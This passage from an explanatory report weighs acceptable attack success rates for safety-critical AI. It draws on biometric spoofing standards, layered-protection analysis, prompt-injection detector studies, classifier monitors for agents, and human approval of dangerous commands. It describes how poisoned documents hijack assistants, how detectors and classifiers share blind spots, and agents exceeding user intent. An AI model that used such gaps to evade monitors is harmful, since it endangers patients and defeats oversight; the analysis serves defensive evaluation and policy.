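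| FIDO BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | None |
| FIDO BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | None |
| FIDO remote face check | 7% | 4% |
| Android Class 3 | 40% (7% recommended) | 7% |
| Android Class 2 | 40% (20% recommended) | 20% |
| Android Class 1 | 40% (30% recommended) | 30% |

A 2018 FIDO draft allowed success rates of up to 20 percent for most kinds of fake and up to 50 percent for the rest. The alliance tightened the limit to 7 percent for the 2020 version, then added the easier 15 percent level a year later.

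### How a laboratory tests a reader

A FIDO laboratory chooses 14 kinds of fake. A layman could make six of them, such as a printed photo from social media, within a day. The other eight, such as a gelatin finger cast from a mould of a stolen print, take some skill and up to a week to make. The laboratory must tailor four of these eight to the technology in the reader.

Fifteen volunteers register with the reader. The laboratory makes one fake of each of 14 kinds for each volunteer, 210 in all, and presents each fake 10 times, which gives 150 presentations of each kind. A reader meets a 15 percent limit if it accepts no kind more than 22 times, and a 7 percent limit if it accepts no kind more than 10 times.

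The laboratory must also check that its fakes are good enough, for example by showing that they fool a similar reader that has no protection against fakes. Google's testers also look for the reader's weakest point before they start counting attempts. For a face reader, they may bend a photo at the cheeks, cut out the eyes and try it from different angles in steps of 10 degrees. They then use the best position for at least 10 attempts on each of at least 10 people.

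Even so, a pass leaves considerable uncertainty about the true acceptance rate. If a reader accepts a fake 10 times in 150, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 11 percent, and it is higher if presentations of the same fake tend to give the same result. For random users, the FIDO Alliance requires the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the limit, but for fakes it checks only the count. It expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by chance. Google recommends a margin of error of five percentage points, and acknowledges that this puts the true rate between 2 and 12 percent.

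FIDO laboratories also do not test silicone masks or other fakes that need an expert, although Google's face test includes 3D-printed masks. The manufacturer receives the recipes for the fakes well in advance, so it can prepare. A certificate therefore covers only known attacks of limited difficulty, as did CAISI's 11 percent hijacking rate, which was measured before its staff wrote new attacks.

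### Each kind of fake, or only the average

FIDO requires a reader to resist each kind of fake separately, while Google relies mainly on averages. The table applies both sets of limits to invented results for two phones, with 150 presentations of each of the 14 kinds of fake.

| | Phone X | Phone Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful kind | 60 of 150 (40%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
| Each of the other 13 kinds | 0 of 150 | 10 of 150 (6.7%) |
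| All kinds together | 60 of 2,100 (2.9%) | 140 of 2,100 (6.7%) |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Android Class 3, required limits | Passes | Passes |
| FIDO remote face check limits | Fails | Fails |

Phone X has the lower average but is much easier to break into, because a thief who knows which fake works will use that one. It resembles the hospital's Assistant A, which failed only against a forged pharmacy letter. Phone X would still meet Google's required limits for the top class, although it would miss the recommended 7 percent for each kind of fake.

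Setting a separate limit for each kind of attack works only if the kinds differ substantially. Under FIDO's definition, the same photo printed on two models of printer counts as two kinds, so some of the 14 kinds a laboratory tests could be near copies. An AI developer who set a limit for each type of prompt injection would face the same problem, and would also have no agreed list of types to start from.

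### Why Google began testing with fakes

Phone makers used to rely on two error rates borrowed from machine learning, which measure how often a reader accepts a random stranger and how often it rejects its owner. In *Better Biometrics in Android P*, Mohan (2018) explained on Google's behalf that these rates don't account for an active attacker, so they are of little use in measuring how well a reader resists attack.

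Google allows a Class 3 reader to accept up to one random stranger in 50,000 and up to 7 percent of fakes, a rate 3,500 times as high. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the phone was almost impossible to break into.

According to Mohan, Google adopted 7 percent as a starting point for other types of reader because most fingerprint readers already scored about that. He expected that the limit might fall as the technology improved, but it is still 7 percent. Aviation regulators also started from past performance, but they counted accidents and worked back to a failure rate. Google based its limit on what readers could do in 2018, not on an estimate of harm, so the limit is weak evidence that 7 percent is a tolerable risk for anything else.

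### Why a phone can tolerate these rates

A phone limits how often a thief can try, but FIDO's required limits are surprisingly loose. For the lowest level of certification, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2025) applies this rule to the first 6.4 days:

acceptance rate for random users × attempts allowed ≤ 0.017

A phone whose biometric reader accepts one stranger in 10,000 could therefore allow 170 attempts. The rule does not cover fakes. A fake that works 7 percent of the time would almost certainly succeed within 170 independent attempts. If the same rule applied to fakes, the phone could not allow even one attempt.

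The FIDO Alliance calls these limits "way too lax" and says it set them to accommodate the PIN settings of certain phones. It recommends a 30-second wait after three failures, doubling with each further attempt, or a switch to another method, such as a PIN, after 16 failures. With those waits, 10 attempts take about an hour and 16 take nearly three days. By the formula for repeated attempts, a fake that works 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries.

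Requiring a PIN, pattern or password at intervals limits how long a thief can attack the biometric reader. Android requires one at least every 72 hours for Class 3 readers and every 24 hours for the weaker classes, which also require one after three incorrect attempts or four idle hours. But at Class 2's limit of a 20 percent attack success rate, at least one of three attempts succeeds 49 percent of the time.

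The thief also needs the phone itself and a copy of its owner's finger or face. The FIDO Alliance assumes that attackers can easily buy the same model to study. But they must steal the owner's phone to break into it, and the owner will probably notice. A gelatin copy of one person's finger is also useless against anyone else's phone.

Finally, Google restricts what a weaker reader can unlock. A Class 2 reader cannot release the protected keys that apps use for tasks such as payments, and apps cannot use a Class 1 reader at all. Biometric Update's *Native smartphone face biometrics can be spoofed, UK consumer groups freaks out* reports a test in which a photograph unlocked 40 percent of 48 new phones. Google said that contactless payments above £45 require a Class 3 reader, so a thief should not have been able to approve one on those phones with the photograph, but could still have read the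 owner's messages.

### Is 7 percent too lenient?

Class 3 readers have no such restriction, and critics have focused on them. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported complaints that, to count as strong, a reader should accept closer to 1 percent of fakes. Frances Zelazny, head of the biometrics company Anonybit, called 7 percent "very very high". Jay Meier of FaceTec, which sells face recognition, called the standard "laughably bad". He pointed out that many people would use their phone's reader for passkeys, which replace passwords for online accounts.

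Both critics work for companies that could gain customers if people distrusted the readers built into phones. Meier's point about passkeys is still a good one, because a reader that once protected only the phone may now protect a bank account or an employer's network. The limit has not changed even though the possible loss has grown. The article also notes that a buyer cannot tell a reader that accepts 1 percent of fakes from one that accepts 7 percent, because both belong to Class 3.

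### Do the same conditions hold for safety-critical AI?

The table compares the phone with two earlier examples.

| Condition | Stolen phone | Hospital's assistant | Car passing an altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can count failures and stop the attacker | Yes | Only if it notices the hidden instructions | No |
| Another method can take over | Yes, a PIN | Yes, a doctor can read the letter | Only if a driver reacts in time |
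| The attacker needs one particular device | Yes | No | No |
| The victim can recover from a successful attack | Often | Not from a fatal dose | Not from a fatal crash |

The hospital's assistant fully meets one condition, and the car doesn't reliably meet any. A bedside drip controller with no network connection would meet the conditions better because an attacker would have to reach it in person, but one successful attack could still kill the patient.

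The FIDO Alliance sets stricter rules for remote face checks, which an attacker can attempt from anywhere without stealing anything. For these checks, it adds the 4 percent overall limit and allows at most five tries.

Biometric readers also benefit from being able to reject uncertain matches. The FIDO Alliance lets a reader reject its real owner up to 5 or 7 percent of the time, depending on the level, and Google allows 10 percent, because the owner can try again or type a PIN. Designers can use this tolerance to make the reader reject more fakes. The hospital's assistant could similarly pass one genuine letter in ten to a doctor unread, but an emergency braking system that ignored one genuine obstacle in ten would kill people.

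FIDO's pass marks don't cover some of the attacks that matter most for AI. For example, an attacker can bypass the camera and feed a false video directly into the software, much as someone might forge the drip controller's sensor readings. For remote face checks, the manufacturer only has to document its protections against this, and the laboratory checks the documents.

The same fingerprint reader can be acceptable in one place and not in another. Suppose a hospital puts a reader with a 7 percent acceptance rate on a cabinet of dangerous drugs. The cabinet asks for a PIN after three failures, and a thief has to stand in the ward with a copy of a nurse's finger. Three of the phone's four conditions hold, and the thief has about a 20 percent chance of opening the cabinet. Breaking into a phone might lead to a payment that a bank can refund, but breaking into the cabinet could lead to a death,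 so the hospital would need a stricter limit than the one on the reader's certificate.

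## Can other safeguards make up for a component that fails one attack in ten?

The strongest case for accepting a modest attack success rate is that the risk depends on how often the whole system fails. The hospital might keep its 7 percent fingerprint reader if a nurse also watched the drug cabinet, and it could apply the same reasoning to its assistant. A corrupted order harms a patient only if it passes every check between the draft and the bedside. Industrial plants run safely with parts that each fail fairly often, because engineers limit how often an accident may happen and use several safeguards together to stay within that limit.

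Layering also seems to make safety easier to demonstrate. By the rule for clean tests, the hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a single safeguard fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. It would need only about 30 clean tests to show that a safeguard fails less than 10 percent of the time. If three such safeguards fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is:

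0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Assuming independence would let the hospital reach roughly the same figure with 90 tests instead of 3,000, so the hospital needs good evidence for that assumption.

### How the process industry counts layers

Chemical plants and fuel depots use a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which became widely known through a 2001 book, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Britain's Buncefield depot and exploded. Afterwards, a group of regulators and companies suggested LOPA as a more consistent way to decide how reliable a depot's safety functions must be, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* from the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator.

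The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and multiplies that by the chance that each layer fails to stop it:

accidents per year = initial faults per year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

In a hypothetical example, a tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the filling one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in 100. The tank would then overflow once in 10,000 years, and an analyst would compare that rate with the site's target.

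*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance written after Buncefield, allows an analyst to count a safeguard only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, without help from another layer. An alarm alone does not qualify because somebody still has to close a valve. If the alarm gives six minutes' warning and the operator needs ten to reach the valve, the analyst must not count the alarm and the operator as a layer.

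A layer is independent if it does not rely on anything that has already failed. If the alarm takes its reading from the stuck gauge, it stays silent, and the expected overflow rate rises to once in 1,000 years. In the simplest form of LOPA, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. A more detailed analysis can accept "sufficient" independence, but the analyst has to study how each part could fail.

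To keep a layer auditable, the operator must continue testing it and keep the records. The guidance also lets a plant claim at most a tenfold reduction for an alarm that runs through its ordinary control system, or for automatic protection that does not comply with the industry's standard. By that rule, an AI filter that stopped 99 percent of attacks in a test would count as stopping at most 90 percent, unless its developer had met the standard.

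The hospital's checks may not deserve even that much credit. If the doctor reads only the assistant's summary of a poisoned letter, she relies on the component that the attack has already defeated. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists cases in which HSE refuses to credit an operator as a layer, such as when the operator depends on the control system's own sensor or has other demands on their time, as most doctors do. Chambers also considers LOPA poorly suited to complex systems, where failures often depend on one another.

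### When one cause defeats several layers

Engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect of a common cause, known as the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer together, and that the rest occur independently. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three layers each fail 10 percent of the time, and 30 percent of those failures come from a common cause that disables all three, then all three fail together about 3 percent of the time (0.03 + 0.07³). That is about 30 times the 0.1 percent rate for independent layers.

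| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding layers soon stops helping because no layer can reduce the first term, βp. At the hospital with 200 poisoned letters a year, three layers would let through one wrong dose in five years if they failed independently, but six a year if 30 percent of each layer's failures had a common cause.

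The model is crude, since a real cause may defeat two layers but not the third. It still shows why it is worth checking what the layers share. HSE's *Control systems* notes that a plant's control and protection systems may share things such as the operator's screen, utilities and management. AI safeguards may share an underlying language model, training data or the document that contains the attack.

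The hospital can also look for a large common cause by sending attacks through the complete chain. If 100 varied attacks all fail, the attack success rate is unlikely to be as high as 3 percent, because a chain with that rate would stop all 100 only about one time in 20. Confirming the 0.1 percent rate would still take about 3,000 tests.

### Two safeguards around a browser agent

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in July 2026, when it tried its 129 browser scenarios both without safeguards and with "auto mode". This mode combines the probes on incoming material with a classifier that checks the agent's outgoing actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported these results for models that reasoned before acting:

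| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | With auto mode | Scenarios broken with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The 0.08 percent is one success in 1,290 attempts, compared with about 406 successes without safeguards. The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are the best evidence for layering, because the safeguards had roughly 400 working attacks to stop on each model, compared with fewer than 50 on Opus 5. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with safeguards, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent.

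Anthropic says that the probes and the classifier "fail independently" because the probes work on incoming data and the classifier works on outgoing actions. This is the developer's own claim, and working at different points does not prove that they fail independently. The design is sensible, though. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the web page or the agent's explanations, so text that fooled the agent cannot fool the classifier directly. The same article says that an injection that takes over the agent still has a chance of getting past the classifier.

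Other Anthropic tests allow a rough check. With probes alone, the success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding fell from 7.03 to 2.09 percent, so about 30 percent of the successes remained. An earlier version of the classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. If all three layers failed independently at these rates, the result would be:

31.5% × 30% × 5.7% = 0.54%

That would mean about seven successes in 1,290 attempts, but Anthropic saw one. The comparison is loose because the numbers come from different tests, but a strong common cause of failure should have produced more than seven successes.

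The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Many of the attacks that still worked after SecPO's training posed as a necessary step in the user's task. The probes might treat such an attack as ordinary text and the classifier might treat it as an authorised action, so both could fail for the same reason.

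Safeguards also vary too much for a buyer to assume that adding one will cut successful attacks by a factor of ten. In computer use, probes alone lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14 to 5.11 percent, and the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. In November 2025, Anthropic's original browser safeguards lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent.

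Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents with 720 attempts on each model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), OpenAI's automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol about threefold, from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded on average without it, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added.

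### What injection detectors miss

A hospital that built its own system might use ready-made detectors instead. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Each detector scores how likely a text is to contain an attack. Biswas set each detector's alarm threshold to flag 1 percent of the harmless prompts in one collection, then used the same threshold on other material.

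| Kind of attack | Missed by ProtectAI's detector | Missed by Meta's larger detector | Missed by Meta's smaller detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak typed by a user | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Instruction in a document to change the form of the answer, such as its language | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors all tend to miss document attacks, even though they come from two suppliers. A language model that Biswas used as a fourth detector also missed 80.5 percent of them. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of attack, the three detectors in the table would miss about 42, 35 and 53 percent of all attacks. A buyer who multiplied these rates would expect 7.6 percent of attacks to get past all three, but about 23 percent would, even if the detectors failed independently within each kind. If every attack were a document attack, the share would be 46 percent.

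Biswas then tested whether the missed attacks mattered by running the document attacks against two small language models with no other defence. Attacks that the two larger detectors had missed worked 38 to 44 percent of the time, and those they had caught worked 37 to 46 percent. The hospital therefore cannot count on a detector to stop the dangerous attacks and miss only the ineffective ones. We would also expect similar rates if detector and model failed independently, so the evidence for a common cause is the shared blind spot.

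The detectors seem to have this blind spot because they react more to harmful wording than to the presence of a hidden instruction. ProtectAI's detector gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 52 percent when they stood alone but 7 percent inside a document. An instruction to change a dose, written in ordinary medical language, might pass for the same reason. The detectors also rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless, with average scores under 1 percent in nearly every test. A hospital that sent a doctor only the letters with borderline scores would miss these attacks.

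Biswas worked alone with small models, and many of the attacks were mild, such as a demand to answer in emoji, so these rates may not apply to a large developer's safeguards. Adding another detector can also help. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), a second classifier flagged 37 of 49 attacks that the first had missed. But an attacker can design an attack to defeat several layers together.

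### A person who confirms each action

Many developers rely on a person as the last safeguard. The earlier estimate of one wrong dose a year at the hospital assumed that doctors and pharmacists catch 19 of every 20 corrupted orders. Data from programming suggest that people can do far worse when they have to approve one request after another.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask users to approve each command before it runs, and they approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, showed each one a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier on the same commands. The table, calculated from Anthropic's figures, shows how the decisions overlapped.

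| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Habit reduced the share the testers blocked from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

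Combining the classifier with the testers would have helped very little. The classifier alone missed 116 commands, and the two together missed 110. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, which would be a common cause of failure.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a mistake. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Doctors are responsible for the orders they sign, so they may do much better. But if the hospital's staff caught only 13.6 percent of the 20 corrupted orders a year, about 17 patients would receive a wrong dose instead of one.

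Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard when time is short, even if the person is attentive. The simulated driver in Zhou and colleagues' tests took 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 60 mph travels about 67 metres in that time. Under the fuel-storage guidance, a driver who cannot act soon enough would not count as a layer of protection.

A hospital can strengthen the human check. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of single requests. They may often reject a plan because they dislike it, but they evidently read it. A doctor might likewise pay more attention to one complete treatment plan than to 30 separate orders. She should also see the original letter and the patient's record, so she does not depend on the assistant's account. The hospital can also add orders with known errors to the queue, remove them before they reach a patient, and count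 how many the staff catch. This would make the human check auditable and replace the assumed 19 in 20 with a measurement.

### Limiting the harm whatever the model does

Detectors, classifiers and human reviewers lower the chance that an attack succeeds, but they have to recognise an attack to stop it. Other safeguards limit what a successful attack can do. In the formula for expected harm, they reduce the harm per success without changing the success rate.

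The difference between a safeguard that stops most attacks and one that sets a physical limit matters most when attacks recur. If 0.1 percent of attacks get past three layers, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A pump that physically cannot deliver more than 10 millilitres an hour stays within that limit however often it is attacked and however well the attack is rehearsed.

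The simplest safeguard is to limit what the system can do. An assistant that can read records and write drafts but has no connection to the pumps cannot change a drip rate, even if an attacker controls it completely. Programmers do something similar when they run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with its classifier switched on. However, somebody must configure each new ability in an isolated environment, and a connection to the outside network breaks the isolation. Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules for actions such as sending private code elsewhere. Despite their name, these rules lower the chance of harm without setting a physical limit, because the classifier still has to recognise the action.

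A fixed maximum for a dose or a speed works when the same value is safe in every case. Ten times the normal dose of a drug may be lethal for everyone, and a pump can block it. But a normal adult dose may kill a small child, so the pump needs a limit for each patient. If it takes the patient's weight from the poisoned letter, the attacker can raise the limit along with the dose. The pump also needs a daily limit, or an attacker could repeat a permitted dose until the total became dangerous.

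Where a fixed maximum is too blunt, a simple controller can supervise the complex one and take over near the edge of the safe range. For the bedside drip, the AI would choose the rate, and a small separate program would compare it with limits set by a nurse. If the rate was outside those limits, the program would return to the last rate the nurse had approved. Engineers can check such a program thoroughly because it does so little, and the program would have to meet the required safety integrity level (SIL) instead of the AI. If a hijacked AI chose a dangerous rate 20 times a year and the program failed to block it once in every 1,000 times, a patient would receive a dangerous rate about once in 50 years.

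Fuel depots made a similar change after the Buncefield explosion. According to Chambers, they had relied on operators both to control tank filling and to reduce its risks, but afterwards they added an electromechanical device as a final layer of protection.

The takeover must come early enough and lead to a safe state. A depot can close a valve and leave the petrol where it is, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe response, since a sudden stop can cause the collision the controller was meant to prevent. Even a separate braking system can act too late, as it often did in the cruise-control tests.

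Making actions reversible gives people time to notice an attack. Claude Code edits files inside a project without asking because programmers can review and undo the changes. The hospital could hold non-urgent orders for an hour to give a pharmacist time to cancel them. But nobody can take back a drug once a nurse has given it, and emergency orders cannot wait an hour.

None of these limits protects a patient from an attack that makes the system do too little. A pump's dose limit can block a lethal dose of insulin, but it can't help a diabetic patient whose insulin order the assistant has left out.

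## Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and by what rule?

No set of safeguards stops every attack, so somebody has to decide whether patients, drivers or workers should bear the remaining risk. Regulators and companies use several rules to decide this. Apart from the biometric pass marks, the established rules set no limit on the attack success rate (ASR). Most start from the harm people may suffer, so a 10 percent ASR alone does not determine whether the risk is acceptable.

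### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires employers to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

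The test favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, because an employer may have to take a precaution that costs more than the monetary value of its benefit. HSE has no formula for how much more. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, mentioned a suggested maximum cost of ten times the benefit.

HSE's inspectors seldom need such calculations, because they can usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. If a new technology has no good practice of its own, the employer should follow whatever existing good practice applies and look for further precautions. HSE presumes the employer will take these unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

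Under ALARP, whether a 10 percent ASR is acceptable therefore depends on whether reducing it further is reasonably practicable. If the hospital could cheaply buy a filter that cut the rate to 2 percent, it would normally have to do so. But a rival's rate of 1 percent would not automatically become the standard, since HSE does not treat a precaution as reasonably practicable just because a few organisations have adopted it.

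HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, adds outer limits for the risk of death.

| One person's risk of death in a year | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them |
| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

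HSE calls these figures guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. It also says the upper limits rarely determine the outcome, because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s, for example, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, a risk below the lowest line in the table. HSE still took firm action where landlords put tenants at risk by skipping cheap safety checks.

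The figures come from the regulation of work and industry, so applying them to hospital patients or drivers is an analogy.

### Benefits, and comparison with the existing system

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their products' risks, which sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and must look for further ways to control any risk that exceeds them. It may argue that the medical benefits outweigh the risk only when further control is not practicable. It then judges all the remaining risks together.

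A device on which one attack in ten succeeds could pass under this standard if it did enough good, but its maker must first fix every weakness it practicably can. The lives saved by a pump, for example, don't excuse leaving such a weakness in place. The risk from attacks is also harder to estimate than the benefit. A clinical trial can measure the benefit, while the risk depends on how often people will attack, which the FDA considers unpredictable.

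European transport regulators use a simpler comparison, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Ziosi and colleagues also describe a related principle that lets an organisation accept a new risk if it has reduced other risks by at least as much. Under this principle, the hospital could accept some deaths from poisoned letters if its assistant prevented more deaths from ordinary prescribing errors.

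### Marginal risk

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also compare risks, but they disagree on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measure marginal risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline is the previous model, a 10 percent ASR is acceptable when that model's ASR was 20 percent and unacceptable when it was 5 percent, even though the new system is equally vulnerable in both cases.

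The baseline can also move with each release. Suppose a developer accepts any new model that causes at most 10 percent more harm than the last one. After eight such releases the harm could more than double, though no release broke the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem and warn that it gets worse when companies measure themselves against one another.

Most frontier developers base a model's precautions on its capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon. A company could stay below every capability threshold and still sell an agent on which one attack in ten succeeds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to add a safety margin to their risk thresholds, to account for tests that underestimate a model and attackers who get around its protections. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave the margin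 out.

### What the law requires of AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them. *Article 9* of the Act requires providers to take measures so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". They must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training.

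The article sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the draft law's approach to acceptable risk unworkable and argued for weighing costs and benefits. Legislators later softened a duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", but the final wording on design still refers to technical feasibility and does not mention cost. Read literally, it could require a provider to make an improvement even when the expense would excuse the provider from making it under ALARP.

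A high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The full text, which the law firm activeMind.legal reprints, requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. If one attack in ten succeeds against a system, its provider would have to argue that this resistance is appropriate to the risks.

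These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in water and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For cars, the Act as adopted in 2024 left the Commission to take the requirements of Articles 9 and 15 into account in future vehicle rules, rather than applying them directly.

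A numerical limit could still come from a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives companies a recognised way to comply with the law. But in *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) say that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process, meaning how developers build and govern a system. They also find no measurable definition of acceptable risk in any major framework, including the AI Act, China's rules, NIST's voluntary framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

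Official guidance for particular industries also lacks a maximum acceptable attack success rate (ASR). Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on devices containing AI asks manufacturers to address threats such as data poisoning and misleading inputs, but doesn't limit how often these may succeed. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies published joint principles for industrial control that advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in plants, whatever their ASR.

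### A limit fixed before the test

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certification process. A public authority first publishes the highest failure probability it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system must stay within that limit. The developer then tests the system on many randomly disturbed inputs and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the limit, and the developer must repeat the test after any material update.

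A limit on the attack success rate can be compared to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. Engineers can measure a failure rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many failures other people should bear.

Their main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. The authority divides this allowance among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

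total risk = sum of (how often each condition occurs × chance of failure in that condition)

Weighting each condition by how often it occurs works for natural glare. It fails when an attacker can create the glare by shining a lamp into the camera, just as it fails for the bedside device's rare trigger. Levy and Perl state that their method measures a system's ordinary reliability and does not cover attacks.

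The one-in-a-billion limit is also beyond the reach of their own statistics. They calculate the bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a measured average can lie from the true one. For 99 percent confidence, even if every test is clean:

tests needed = ln(100) ÷ (2 × limit²)

A limit of 1 percent requires about 23,000 tests, which is practical. A limit of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion tests. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and that safe systems could fail certification as a result. Another part of the method assumes that a model's confidence scores follow a bell curve, an assumption that often fails for language models. Their braking example includes no measurements, and they leave a test on a real deployed system to future work.

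A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the second with attacks by skilled testers. It would then have to specify the testers' skill, knowledge and number of attempts, because the measured attack success rate depends heavily on them.

Other objections apply to any single number. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A limit also gives a developer no reason to improve a system that has passed, which is why HSE combines its limits with the continuing duty to reduce risk. Levy and Perl admit that AI, unlike aviation, has no long accident record from which to derive a limit.

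These are good reasons to set different limits for different harms and to review them, as engineers already do with safety integrity levels. They are weaker reasons for having no limit, because a hospital that uses an assistant with a 10 percent attack success rate has accepted that rate even if nobody wrote it down.

### The case for tolerating a modest rate

The best argument for deploying an imperfect system is that people also die when deployment is delayed. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills several people a year but saves many more by powering lifts, heating and life-support machines. If an AI system prevented 20 deaths a year and attacks on it caused one, keeping it switched off would result in 19 more deaths a year.

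That calculation compares the system only with having no system, but the hospital may also be able to buy the same system with better protection or give it less authority. Attacks may also kill people other than those who benefit from the system. HSE holds that everyone is entitled to a certain level of protection, so it normally rejects any risk above its upper limit, however large the benefits.

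Consent matters for the same reason. HSE's limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers. A doctor may know she is using an AI assistant and get some benefit from it, while her patient may not know it exists. A pedestrian has no say in which cars read road signs by camera.

Supporters of AI can also point out that attackers deceive people as well as AI systems, and that Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If a forged letter would fool one doctor in five but an assistant only one time in ten, replacing the doctor's judgement with the assistant's seems like an improvement.

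For a fair comparison, the hospital would have to try the same attacks on both, because people and machines are vulnerable to different attacks. For example, Ma and colleagues' disguised road signs fooled two production cars far more often than they fooled people. A person may recognise an odd request that an AI system would obey, but may be more likely to give in to repeated questions.

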